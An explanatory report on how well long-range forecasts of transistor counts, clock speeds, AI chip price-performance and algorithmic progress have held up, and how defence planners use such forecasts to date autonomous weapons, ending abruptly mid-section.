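# Twenty-year forecasts of computing power and their use in planning autonomous weapons

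## What does a twenty-year forecast of computing power say, and why do defence planners want one?

A forecast of computing power is an estimate of how much computing a machine will provide, or a sum of money will buy, at a future date. Most forecasters assume that a quantity that has doubled at a steady pace for decades will continue to do so. The forecast horizon is the time between making the forecast and the date it is about.

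Since the 1980s defence planners have used these forecasts to judge when machines would reach autonomous combat capability, the ability to find, select and attack targets, or manoeuvre in combat, without continuous human control. The Pentagon's first long-range plan for drones, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Roadmap 2000-2025* (2001), described more processing on board as "the key enabler of autonomous operations". Commercial firms dominated information processing, so the field received one per cent of some $1.24 billion in military research on drones. Planners had to forecast advances in processing because the Pentagon depended on these firms but did not direct their work.

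### What "computing power" can mean

Computing power has no single unit. Clock speed is the number of basic cycles a processor completes per second, measured in hertz. A gigahertz is a billion cycles per second and a terahertz is a thousand billion. Clock speed doesn't measure how much work the processor does in each cycle. MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, partly accounts for this. A one-gigahertz chip that completes two instructions per cycle runs at 2,000 MIPS, while one that needs two cycles per instruction runs at 500. But an instruction can do more work on one design than on another, so MIPS is a poor way to compare processors of different designs.

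People who study AI mostly count FLOP instead. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP per second measures speed, and total FLOP measures the size of a computation. A computer that runs for a day at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second performs about $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. A drone needs enough speed to steer round a tree in time, but developers can take weeks to train the software that recognises the tree, so the total is what matters for training.

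Price-performance is the computing speed that a given amount of money buys. Kott (2019), then chief scientist of the US Army's research laboratory, used it in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* to show how a trend can continue when the underlying technology changes. The number of computations per second that $1,000 buys rose fairly smoothly from 1900 to the early 2000s, through mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes and transistors. Each technology levelled off and another took over. A forecast of growth in transistor performance alone would fail if transistors levelled off, even if another technology took over.

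Moore's law is a forecast about transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later of the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number on a chip was doubling at regular intervals, now usually given as about two years. The law describes the industry's record, or "historical performance, not physics", as the Office of the Secretary of Defense put it. People also apply it loosely to speed and cost. O'Hanlon's paper for the Brookings Institution, *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, gave it as a doubling of the "capacity and speed" of computers every 18 to 24 months.

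The Pentagon's 2001 roadmap also moves from transistor counts to processor speed within a few sentences. Its planners inferred that computing power would rise in step with transistor counts, then projected that processor speed would double every 18 months and reach a terahertz by 2013. Transistor counts did keep climbing as they expected, from roughly 10 million per chip in 2000 to more than a billion by about 2015, according to O'Hanlon. But clock speeds levelled off at a few gigahertz in the mid-2000s, so the speed forecast was too high by a factor of a few hundred.

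Cost can also follow a different trend from transistor counts, so engineers may know how to make a denser chip that few customers can afford. In an example from the same roadmap, the equipment for one chip production line cost $12,000 in 1968 and $12 million in 2000 for the same output.

None of these measures includes algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that gets the same result from less computation. If a programmer finds a way to recognise a tank with a tenth of the operations, an existing computer can do work that would otherwise have needed one ten times as fast. Effective compute is the computation used multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year, so a hundredfold gain in hardware and a tenfold gain in algorithms make a thousandfold gain in effective compute. A forecaster who predicts the hardware correctly can therefore still be wrong about the year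 in which a machine will be able to recognise the tank.

### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity that doubles every $d$ years grows over $T$ years by a factor of $2^{T/d}$. Over twenty years, a small difference in $d$ makes a very large difference in this factor.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 20 years | Growth over 20 years | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 20 | about 1,000,000 | 10 |
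| 18 months | 13.3 | about 10,000 | 15 |
| 24 months | 10 | about 1,000 | 20 |
| 36 months | 6.7 | about 100 | 30 |

The Office of the Secretary of Defense gave the doubling time in Moore's law as 12 to 18 months, O'Hanlon as 18 to 24 months and Kott as about two years. Over twenty years, these doubling times give increases of anywhere from a thousandfold to a millionfold. O'Hanlon's own transistor counts point to a slower rate. They rose a hundredfold in fifteen years, which is 6.6 doublings, or one every 27 months. At that rate, the increase over twenty years would be a little under 500-fold.

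A planner usually wants to know when computing power will reach a given level, rather than what level it will reach by a given date. The time to grow by a factor $R$ is $d \times \log_2 R$, where $d$ is the doubling time. Because this time grows only with the logarithm of $R$, even a large error in the estimated requirement shifts the date by just a few doubling times. Suppose the planner has underestimated by a factor of ten how much computing a task needs. Ten is about 3.3 doublings, so the forecast date is about five years too early if computing power doubles every 18 months, and ten years too early if it doubles every 36.

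The same calculation can check published dates. The 2001 roadmap listed gigahertz chips as on sale that year and gave 2013 as the date for a terahertz chip. Going from one gigahertz to one terahertz takes about ten doublings, so at 18 months per doubling the terahertz chip would arrive in about 2016. The 2013 date requires a doubling roughly every 14 months. The next edition, *UAV Roadmap 2002*, gave a date of 2015 to 2020.

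### Why twenty years

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, estimate that a major US weapons programme takes about two decades to go from concept to first operational use, after ten years or more of basic science. Most business forecasts look only one to five years ahead. An army choosing a vehicle concept today therefore has to predict what computers the vehicle will carry in the 2040s. It may face an enemy with better weapons if it expects too little of them, and the programme will stall while it waits for technology if it expects too much. Kott thinks the US Army expected too much in its Future Combat Systems programme, and that forecasters in the 1990s should have seen that the technology was decades away.

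The Pentagon's planners chose a similar period for a different reason. Their 2001 roadmap covered 25 years because a capability demonstrated in a laboratory usually took 15 years to become an operational system, which was then developed for another ten.

Recent figures are lower. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviews the most expensive US weapon programmes. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) gives an average of just over 12 years from programme start to initial operational capability, which usually means that some units have the system in its minimum useful form and can operate and maintain it. The 43 programmes that had already reached that point took 11 years on average. GAO counts from the start of the programme and Kott and Perconti count from the concept, so both figures can be right only if about eight years of preparation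 come before the programme starts. The 12-year average also leaves out six programmes that have yet to set a new date, most of them because of long delays.

The Defense Department also has a faster route, which should take five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes on it started with immature technology, and GAO found that many of these struggled to get it ready in time. This suggests that a programme does not need a twenty-year forecast if it can build on finished technology, but probably does if its central component does not exist yet, as has mostly been the case for autonomous weapons.

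O'Hanlon's working hypothesis is that twenty years is far enough ahead to require real extrapolation, yet near enough for current laboratory research to inform the forecast. Since many defence systems take a couple of decades to develop, much of what a unit will receive in twenty years should already exist in some early form. This argument is good for engines or missile seekers but weaker for software, where a new method can go from a first paper to general use within a few years. A survey of today's laboratories would therefore miss most of the software methods that arrive in the second decade. The twenty-year horizon is still in use nonetheless, for example in the NATO Science & Technology Organization's *Science and Technology Trends 2025-2045*.

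### From a curve to a fielding date

Planners use a forecast of computing power to estimate when a weapon could be fielded. They project how computing power will grow and assume how much of it a task requires. They take the year in which the projection reaches that requirement as the date of the capability, then add time for engineering, testing and purchase to get a fielding date.

In an invented example, a computer small enough for a drone performs $10^{12}$ FLOP per second, but picking out a camouflaged vehicle in live video needs $10^{15}$. Closing this thousandfold gap takes about ten doublings, or twenty years if computing power doubles every 24 months. If the 15 years from laboratory to service began only then, a unit would receive the drone in year 35. Planners avoid this delay by starting the programme before the chip exists, and the designers rely on the forecast that it will be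 available in time.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense worked in much this way in 2001. Its planners collected the needs of US commanders, drew trend lines, which they called "Moore's Laws", for engines, sensors, data links and processors, and used them to estimate when the technology would be ready. From the trend in processor speed, they expected drones to map sea mines in the surf zone in near real time by 2002, and in real time by 2016. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows by a factor of about 650 over those fourteen years, which would be the increase the planners thought real-time mapping needed. The 2005 edition extended these forecasts to air-to-air combat within two decades, according to *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2005).

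Each link can fail while the others hold:

- **The curve.** Growth can slow, or the planner can project the wrong measure, as with clock speed.
- **The requirement.** Nobody has yet built a machine that does the task, so the figure is a guess. Better algorithms lower it. An enemy who learns to use decoys raises it.
- **The capability.** An aircraft can carry ample computing and still lack the sensor or the software. The 2001 roadmap lists pattern recognition as a need next to processor speed, and a single $13 million project made up all the military research under that heading.
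- **The fielding.** Budgets, tests and doctrine have their own pace. O'Hanlon, looking back at his forecasts from 2000, found it hardest to predict what military organisations would do with new technology.

If a planner gives each of the four an 80 per cent chance of holding, and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 41 per cent. Errors can also cancel. If hardware falls behind the curve but algorithms improve faster than expected, the capability may still arrive in the forecast year. Whether it arrives on time is therefore weak evidence about whether the curve was right.

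### When has a capability arrived?

People can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether a forecast came true, because a capability matures in stages. It is *demonstrated* when it works in a test. It is *fielded* when a military unit has it and can operate it, roughly what GAO calls initial operational capability. It is in *routine combat use* when forces at war use it regularly.

US programmes use a finer scale of nine technology readiness levels. At level 7 a prototype works in an operational setting, at level 8 the finished system has passed its tests, and at level 9 it has worked in missions. Level 9 does not require routine combat use, since GAO also counts missions flown in operational testing.

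When Kott and Perconti scored forecasts from the 1990s about the year 2020, they counted a technology as achieved if it had reached level 8. They also accepted a system that was on sale, or in operational use even as an experiment, in any technologically developed country. They wanted to test forecasts of technology alone, and reasoned that fielding and combat depend on politics and on whether a war breaks out. This standard is fair to the forecasters and suits someone who manages research. It is generous for a planner who wants to know what equipment an enemy brigade will have, because one finished prototype anywhere in the world is enough to meet it. Even within their study, the same forecasts are 76, 81 or 89 per cent accurate depending on the measure.

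Whether a forecast was right depends on which stage of development it is judged by. Suppose someone predicted in 2000 that drones would hunt tanks unaided by 2020. A system passes its tests in 2017, a battalion receives it in 2022, and armies at war use it every day by 2026. The forecast was right with three years to spare if judged by the tests, but two years too early if judged by fielding and six years too early if judged by daily combat use. The 2001 roadmap gives dates for technology becoming "available for fielding", which lies somewhere between passing tests and reaching a battalion.

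## How well have forecasts of computer hardware held up?

Forecasts of transistor counts have held up better than forecasts of clock speeds. Transistor counts have roughly doubled every two years for half a century, as Moore said they would. The chip industry's engineers forecast a seventeenfold increase in clock speeds, but speeds stopped rising about four years later.

### Transistor counts

In 1965 Moore, who ran research at the Californian chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, plotted five points for the number of components on the most economical chips from 1959 to 1964. He drew a line through them and extended it to 1975, according to the Computer History Museum's timeline entry *1965*. The line showed the number doubling every year. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* forecast as many as 65,000 components on a chip by 1975. The number doubled nine times between 1965 and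 1975 instead of ten, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Better, Cheaper Chips*, so the forecast was too high by a factor of two.

Ten years later, at Intel, Moore examined the sources of this growth. Annual doubling implied a 65,000-fold increase since 1959, and Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, concluded that much of it had to come from packing components more densely, since chips had not grown enough to explain it. Line widths fell from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975, which makes a chip 25 times denser if the gaps between the lines shrink equally. The rest of the increase came from larger chips and tighter layouts. Moore thought designers had little left to gain from layout, and expected growth to slow by about 1980. He wrote that the new rate "might approximate a doubling every two years" (quoted in Mollick, 2006).

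The revision from annual doubling to doubling every two years mattered far more than the factor of two in the first forecast. Over the twenty years to 1995, the two rates give results that differ by a factor of about a thousand.

Nine doublings put the 1975 chip at about 32,000 components. Doubling every two years from then gives 1.6 trillion in 2026. Nvidia's Rubin, an AI processor announced in January 2026, has 336 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). But one Rubin consists of two full-size chips, as the technology site Wccftech reported, so the number per chip is nearer 168 billion. After 51 years, the two-year rule is therefore about five times too high for the whole processor and nine times too high per chip, which puts actual hardware four to six years behind the rule. Moore's own forecast was further off because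 he expected annual doubling to continue to about 1980. That gives nearly 9 trillion components in 2026, some 25 to 50 times too high.

These comparisons are rough because the 1975 chip was a memory chip, and memory chips hold more transistors per square millimetre than processors do. Still, they imply an average doubling time of 2.2 to 2.3 years, close to the 2.12 years that The Stochastic Parrot's *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026) found using an automated regression on Wikipedia's list of microprocessors since 1970. That list mixes phone chips with server chips, so it is weak evidence about any recent slowdown.

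Transistor density has grown more slowly than transistor counts. Lee (2026) reported in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* that IBM's newest laboratory chip has nearly twice the density of the one it showed in 2021. That is one doubling in about five years, and IBM expects the chip to take up to five more to reach the market. Manufacturers have kept the count per product rising faster than this partly by joining several chips into one package. A forecaster who counts transistors per package will now disagree with one who counts them per square millimetre about whether Moore's law still holds.

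### Why clock speeds stopped rising

For decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Moore noticed this in 1965. Semiconductor Engineering's entry *Moore's Law* quotes him on "higher speed for the same power per unit area". In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rule, known as Dennard scaling.

A transistor uses power each time it switches, roughly

$$P = C V^2 f$$

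where $C$ is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), $V$ is the supply voltage and $f$ is the clock speed. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by a factor $k$ and lower the voltage by the same factor. Capacitance falls by $k$ and $V^2$ by $k^2$, while the clock can run $k$ times faster. Power per transistor therefore falls by $k^2$. So does the area of each transistor, and the heat from each square millimetre stays the same. In a typical generation $k$ was about 1.4, which gave designers twice as many transistors, each running 40 per cent faster, for no extra heat.

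The rule depends on the voltage continuing to fall, but around 2005 it nearly stopped falling. A transistor switches on at a threshold voltage, and as engineers lower that threshold, the current that leaks through the transistor when it is off grows exponentially. With supply voltages stuck near one volt, power per transistor no longer falls if the clock speeds up by $k$, but the same area still holds $k^2$ times as many transistors. The heat from that area would double with each generation, so designers held the clock speed at a few gigahertz instead.

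Chipmakers used the extra transistors to build parallel processors, so total throughput kept growing. An ordinary processor now has several cores, each of which can run its own program, and a graphics chip has thousands of simpler units that do arithmetic at the same time. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* reports that the speed of AI chips in 16-bit arithmetic rises by 36 per cent a year. At that rate, speed increases more than 400-fold in twenty years, with hardly any of the gain coming from higher clock speeds.

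Parallel processors only help with work that programmers can divide. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, the program can never run more than ten times as fast, however many processors share the rest. Image recognition is easy to divide because a chip can process the patches of a picture at the same time. A planner who projected clock speed in 2001 was wrong, but the mistake mattered less for a drone that has to recognise vehicles than it would have for software that works through a long chain of logical steps.

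### The industry's own roadmap

It would be easy to blame the missed clock speeds on outsiders who misread Moore's law. But the people who made the chips got them wrong too. In 2001 the semiconductor industries of the US, Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan issued a joint fifteen-year outlook, the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001). Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues put the number of contributors at 839. For high-performance processors they expected the following:

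| Year | Clock speed | Supply voltage | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 GHz | 1.1 V | 130 W |
| 2004 | 4.0 GHz | 1.0 V | 160 W |
| 2007 | 6.7 GHz | 0.7 V | 190 W |
| 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 0.6 V | 218 W |
| 2013 | 19.3 GHz | 0.5 V | 251 W |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 0.4 V | 288 W |

The forecast was good for three years. At the end of 2004 Intel was selling a processor that ran at 3.8 gigahertz. In 2016 the fastest ordinary processors ran at a little over 4, so by then the forecast was too high by a factor of about seven. (The Pentagon's terahertz by 2013 was another fifty times higher than the industry's figure for that year.)

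Most of the error comes from the voltage forecast. Power rises with the square of the voltage, so the forecast fall from 1.1 volts to 0.4 would have cut power by a factor of 7.6. If the voltage had stayed at 1.1, the 2016 chip would have used roughly 2,200 watts in an area of about three square centimetres. To get back to 288 watts, its designers would have had to slow the clock by the same factor, to 3.8 gigahertz. This matches what manufacturers sold partly by luck, since the calculation ignores leakage and real voltages did fall a little. But it suggests that the 839 experts made one large mistake, about voltage, which led to their error about clock speeds.

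A reader in 2001 could have seen signs of this. The 1999 edition had forecast that the lowest voltage would fall to 0.3 volts by 2014, but the 2001 edition forecast only 0.4 volts by 2016. The 2001 edition also marked in red every value that nobody yet knew how to manufacture, and most of the red began within five years. It warned that it would be "a serious mistake" to treat any number in the roadmap as sure to happen. The tables were targets as much as forecasts, because they showed what the industry would need to invent to stay on trend.

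On the other hand, the industry's recent forecasts had been too cautious. Semiconductor Digest noted that chipmakers had reached the 130-nanometre generation a year before the date in the 1999 edition, and expected the next generation two years early. The industry therefore had little reason to doubt its schedule.

Later editions of the roadmap repeatedly lowered the forecast clock speeds, and by 2013 the expected growth was 4 per cent a year. By then, the futurist Ray Kurzweil had already used the older forecasts in his chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*. The chart combines measurements for 1976 to 1999 with the roadmap's forecasts for 2001 to 2016, so forecasts make up more than a third of the period it covers.

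The same 2001 edition was about right on transistor counts. Its contributors expected the number of transistors on a processor to double only every three years and to reach 8.8 billion in 2016. AMD's first Instinct accelerators, graphics chips adapted for AI that went on sale in 2017, had between 5.7 and 12.5 billion. The same experts, using one model of the processors for both forecasts, were wrong by a factor of seven on another measure.

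### How fast errors grow

One company's chips and one industry's roadmap are only a few cases. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested forecasting rules on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. It used hindcasting, which means fitting a rule to the data up to a past date, forecasting the later years, and comparing those forecasts with the actual data.

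Nagy and colleagues tested six rules for forecasting costs. Under the generalised form of Moore's law, the cost of a unit falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which an aircraft engineer proposed in 1936, it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Goddard's law uses annual production instead, on the theory that economies of scale lower costs. The other three were a delayed version of Wright's law and two combinations of rules. One of the combinations fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it.

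Wright's law forecast most accurately, with Moore's law close behind. Wright's law predicts that cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of production, while Moore's law predicts a fixed percentage fall each year. They perform alike because production of most technologies grows exponentially, in which case both laws describe the same curve. Their forecasts would differ if production stalled, but the data contain few such cases. The follow-up study *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from the two laws usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, so a planner cannot use one law to check the other.

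Errors grew faster than the forecast horizon. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of solar electricity, with an expected error of a factor of two for 2020 and about five for 2030.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived a formula for this growth. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Dropping the other 13 makes progress look more predictable than it is, since a forecaster in 1960 could not have known that nuclear electricity would be one of them.

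They treat progress as a random walk with drift. If $y_t$ is the natural logarithm of the cost in year $t$, then

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the drift, the average change per year, and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. Each shock is permanent, so after a bad year the cost continues from its new, higher level instead of returning to the old trend line, and forecast errors accumulate.

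To forecast $\tau$ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost and extend the average drift of the last $m$ yearly changes. The expected squared error, in units of $K^2$, is

$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The term $\tau$ comes from shocks that will happen before the target date. The term $\tau^2/m$ comes from estimating the drift from a limited record, and the fraction in front comes from estimating $K$ as well. For a twenty-year forecast, future shocks and the error in the estimated drift contribute equally if the record is also twenty years long, and the drift error contributes more if the record is shorter.

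Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts of up to twenty years, using only six years of data for each. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large throughout, because fast years tend to follow fast years and slow years slow ones. They added a correlation parameter $\theta$, which they set at 0.63 to match the data. If $A$ stands for the sum in brackets above, $\tau+\tau^2/m$, the variance of the error becomes

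$$\frac{K^2}{1+\theta^2}\left[\left((1+\theta)^2-\frac{2\theta}{m}\right)A-2\theta\right]$$

For the cost of a transistor they had 38 years of data, with a drift of −0.50 a year and a $K$ of 0.24. Putting these into the formula gives the following, where the typical error is one standard deviation, so that about two forecasts in three should fall within it:

| Horizon | Forecast fall in cost | Typical error in cost | Typical error in date |
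|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 12-fold | factor of 2.1 | 1.5 years |
| 10 years | 150-fold | factor of 3.2 | 2.3 years |
| 20 years | 22,000-fold | factor of 6.1 | 3.6 years |

The cost of a transistor should fall between 3,600-fold and 135,000-fold over twenty years. For 95 per cent confidence, the range widens to between about 600-fold and 800,000-fold. Even so, a planner's estimate of when transistors will reach a given cost would typically be off by less than four years.

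Memory chip costs are harder to forecast because they fell almost as fast, with a drift of −0.45, but were noisier, with a $K$ of 0.38. The typical error at twenty years is therefore a factor of 18, equivalent to more than six years of progress. Farmer and Lafond found that faster improvement was also noisier across all the technologies they studied.

Shorter records also make forecasts less accurate. With the simpler formula and the transistor's noise level, cutting the record from 37 yearly changes to ten raises the typical twenty-year error from a factor of four to a factor of eight. Moore had about five years of data in 1965. At the same noise level, a ten-year forecast from that much data is typically off by a factor of six, but his was off by only a factor of two.

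The study provides limited evidence about twenty-year forecasts for computers. A twenty-year hindcast needs at least 26 years of data, and only nine of the 53 series are that long. Two of those, transistors and memory chips, are computer hardware. The others include milk, aluminium and polystyrene. Forecasts more than eleven years ahead also show signs of bias, with progress slightly slower than forecast. The study covers only cost.

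Still, if clock speeds had been as noisy as transistor costs, the formula implies that a fifteen-year forecast would have missed by a factor of seven or more about one time in five. Planners should therefore have allowed for an error like the clock-speed failure, even though it looked like the breakdown of a law.

### AI chips and the computation used for training

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated on November 5, 2026, has the newest measurements. Since 2023 the performance that an average dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49 per cent a year (90 per cent confidence interval: 36 to 66 per cent), doubling every 1.7 years. The research group divided the combined computing performance of all the chips sold in each quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them.

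Price-performance rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A forecaster who measured the trend in mid-2024 would have found much slower growth than one who measured it at the end of 2025. Three years is too short a record in any case, because Farmer and Lafond's formula involves dividing by zero when there are only three yearly changes.

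Comparisons over longer periods give different rates. Nvidia's GB300, which reached buyers in 2025, offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100 from 2016. That is also a doubling every 1.7 years. But Epoch AI's study of 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 found a doubling time of about 2.5 years. Over twenty years, the faster rate gives roughly a 3,000-fold gain and the slower one a 250-fold gain. Some of the gap may arise because the older study covered graphics chips of all kinds, while the newer one covered AI chips and weighted them by sales.

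All of these figures use the peak speed on the specification sheet, which real programs rarely reach. They also vary by buyer. The H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules and sold in China, delivered about a third as much performance per dollar as the standard H100, though Epoch AI calls prices in restricted markets especially uncertain. An American planner who estimated an opponent's computing power from the average price would have overestimated it about threefold in this case.

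The computation used to train leading AI models has grown much faster than any of this. Epoch AI estimates that for frontier language models it has risen fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six, which means it doubles about every five months. It has grown about 10,000-fold over that period, while Moore's law would have given eightfold growth.

Epoch AI split the growth in training computation since 2018 into three parts: the speed of each chip rose 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips per training run 1.69-fold, and the length of the run 1.53-fold. Chip speed thus kept doubling every two years, so anyone who applied Moore's law to it in 2018 was right. But faster chips account for only about a quarter of the total growth, measured in doublings.

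The other three quarters cost money, because doubling the number of chips, or the time they run, doubles the cost. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of the largest training runs, counting hardware, energy and staff, had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI now puts the rate at 3.5-fold. If training computation grows fivefold a year and cost grows 3.5-fold, nearly eight in every ten doublings come from spending. The rest come from computation per dollar, which grows about 1.4-fold a year, again close to Moore's law.

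No chip forecast covered this spending, because it depends on what investors expect AI to earn. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that the computing power used to train notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Over fifteen years, that compounds to a more than four-billion-fold increase, compared with 180-fold from doubling every two years.

Spending helps a weapon's designers much more in the data centre than on the aircraft. A developer can rent 100,000 chips for training, but a drone has room for only a few and can power and cool even fewer, so its onboard computing power depends on performance per chip and per watt.

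## Can progress in algorithms be forecast in the same way?

Researchers have measured algorithmic progress in image recognition, language models and several older kinds of software, and it has often matched or beaten Moore's law. But it is much harder to extrapolate. Recent estimates for language models range from less than twofold to tenfold a year. Over twenty years, those rates would compound to a gain of between several thousandfold and $10^{20}$-fold.

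### Measuring progress at a fixed level of performance

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by tracking how much computation it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet set the record for sorting photographs into categories. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained newer networks until they matched AlexNet's performance. By 2019 reaching that level took 44 times less computation, according to the summary in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024).

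If training AlexNet took 44 days on a 2012 machine, the 2019 method would take one day on the same machine. A 44-fold reduction is about 5.5 halvings in seven years, so the computation required halved roughly every 15 months. Moore's law gives an 11-fold gain over the same period, so the 2019 method would take about two hours on a 2019 machine.

The halving time depends heavily on the accuracy level the researcher picks. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu estimated 7.7 months for networks that label 60 per cent of pictures correctly, which is close to AlexNet's level. For 88 per cent, near the record at the time, they got 0.7 months. Only the newest networks reach 88 per cent, so the data cover a very short period and a few networks released in quick succession can dominate them. Even near AlexNet's level, their halving time is half what Hernandez and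 Brown's figures imply.

### Twenty-year records from older software

Language models have been improving for too short a time to test a twenty-year forecast, but some older software has a long enough record. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked at chess and Go programs, factoring, physics simulations, two kinds of mathematical problem-solver and some machine learning. Gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware, and fairly smooth from year to year. In machine learning, AI Impacts, a research group that summarised the report, described "steeply diminishing progress in percentage accuracy over recent decades". A planner who extended that trend in 2013 would have failed to predict most of the progress neural networks have made since.

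Rates of improvement also vary widely around the average. Sherry and Thompson's *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) covers more than 100 families of algorithms. For problems with a million inputs, between 30 and 43 per cent of the families improved faster than hardware, while many others hardly improved.

Ho and colleagues describe two comparisons that span about twenty years. One is of SAT solvers, programs that check whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true at once. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran 2019 solvers on a computer from 1999 and solvers from the early 2000s on a computer from 2019. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so algorithms had contributed about as much as hardware.

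The other example, linear programming, is less encouraging for a forecaster. Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest way to supply several bases. Bixby found that successive versions of one software package became more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995, doubling in speed about every eight months. If that trend had continued for another twenty years, the software would have become almost 400 million times faster again. Koch and colleagues measured a ninefold gain from about 2001 to 2020, and a fiftyfold gain for the harder version of the problem, in which some quantities must be whole numbers.

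These ratios understate progress because they leave out problems that the old solvers could not finish, but that can hardly explain such a large discrepancy. Eight months is also almost exactly the halving time that Ho and colleagues later found for language models.

### Language models

Ho and colleagues collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, along with each one's score at predicting the next word in standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error $L$ to its size and training data:

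$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), $D$ is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. $E$ is the error that would remain however large the model and its dataset became. They then accounted for time by assuming that each year's better methods make a model perform as if $N$ were larger by a factor $e^{a}$ and $D$ by a factor $e^{b}$. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so better algorithms alone multiply effective compute by $e^{a+b}$ each year, and the computation needed for a given error halves every $\ln 2/(a+b)$ years.

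The paper's best estimate of the halving time is 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. In the conference version, the 90 per cent interval is about 2 to 22 months.

Ho and colleagues then calculated effective compute, which multiplies the growth in computation by the gain from better algorithms. Between 2014 and 2023, the computation that developers used grew about a million-fold, and algorithms improved performance as much as 22,000 times more computation would have. Together these make a 22-billion-fold increase, and computation accounts for 58 per cent of the doublings. The 22,000 figure is a pooled estimate from ten versions of the model, and the 8.4-month halving time would give only about 7,400. The researchers also warn that they never observed a gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data.

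Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) points out that the companies with the largest datasets probably also have the best algorithms. This can bias the statistical model's estimate of how much extra data helps. If that estimate is too low, the estimated rate of algorithmic progress will be too high. Whitfill's rough first estimate is that the rate is about nine times too high, which would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years.

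Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the algorithms directly by training small Transformers (the design behind today's language models, introduced in 2017) and replacing modern components with older ones, one at a time. Most components saved less than half the computation. They also trained an LSTM, the older design that Transformers displaced. All the tested changes together, including the switch from LSTMs, gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous allowances for what they had not tested, the total stayed under 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

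The researchers traced most of the missing progress to gains that grow with scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they required better performance. Extrapolating to the computation used for notable models in 2023, they estimated a 352-fold gain from the switch to Transformers. A better balance between model size and training data, which developers adopted in 2022, multiplies the gain by 3.7 at that scale, and all other improvements multiply it by 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. An earlier version of the study gave 6,930-fold, the figure that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes.

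For a developer with a small compute budget of $10^{16}$ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in ten years, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives.

Scale also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the model chosen for comparison. For example, a series of ever larger Transformers might all use "mixture of experts", a technique that runs only part of the model for each word. Their efficiency rises by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage grows with size. But they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so that comparison shows no progress. A forecaster who compares them with LSTMs can therefore measure a steady exponential trend even when nobody is inventing new algorithms.

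The weak point of this study is its extrapolation, since the LSTM experiments stopped below $10^{17}$ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the 2023 models. The cause of the pattern is also open to dispute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large models, but suggests that developers may have looked for algorithms that suit large models because they were scaling up. If computing budgets stopped growing, developers might look for and find other improvements.

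Newer estimates have not converged:

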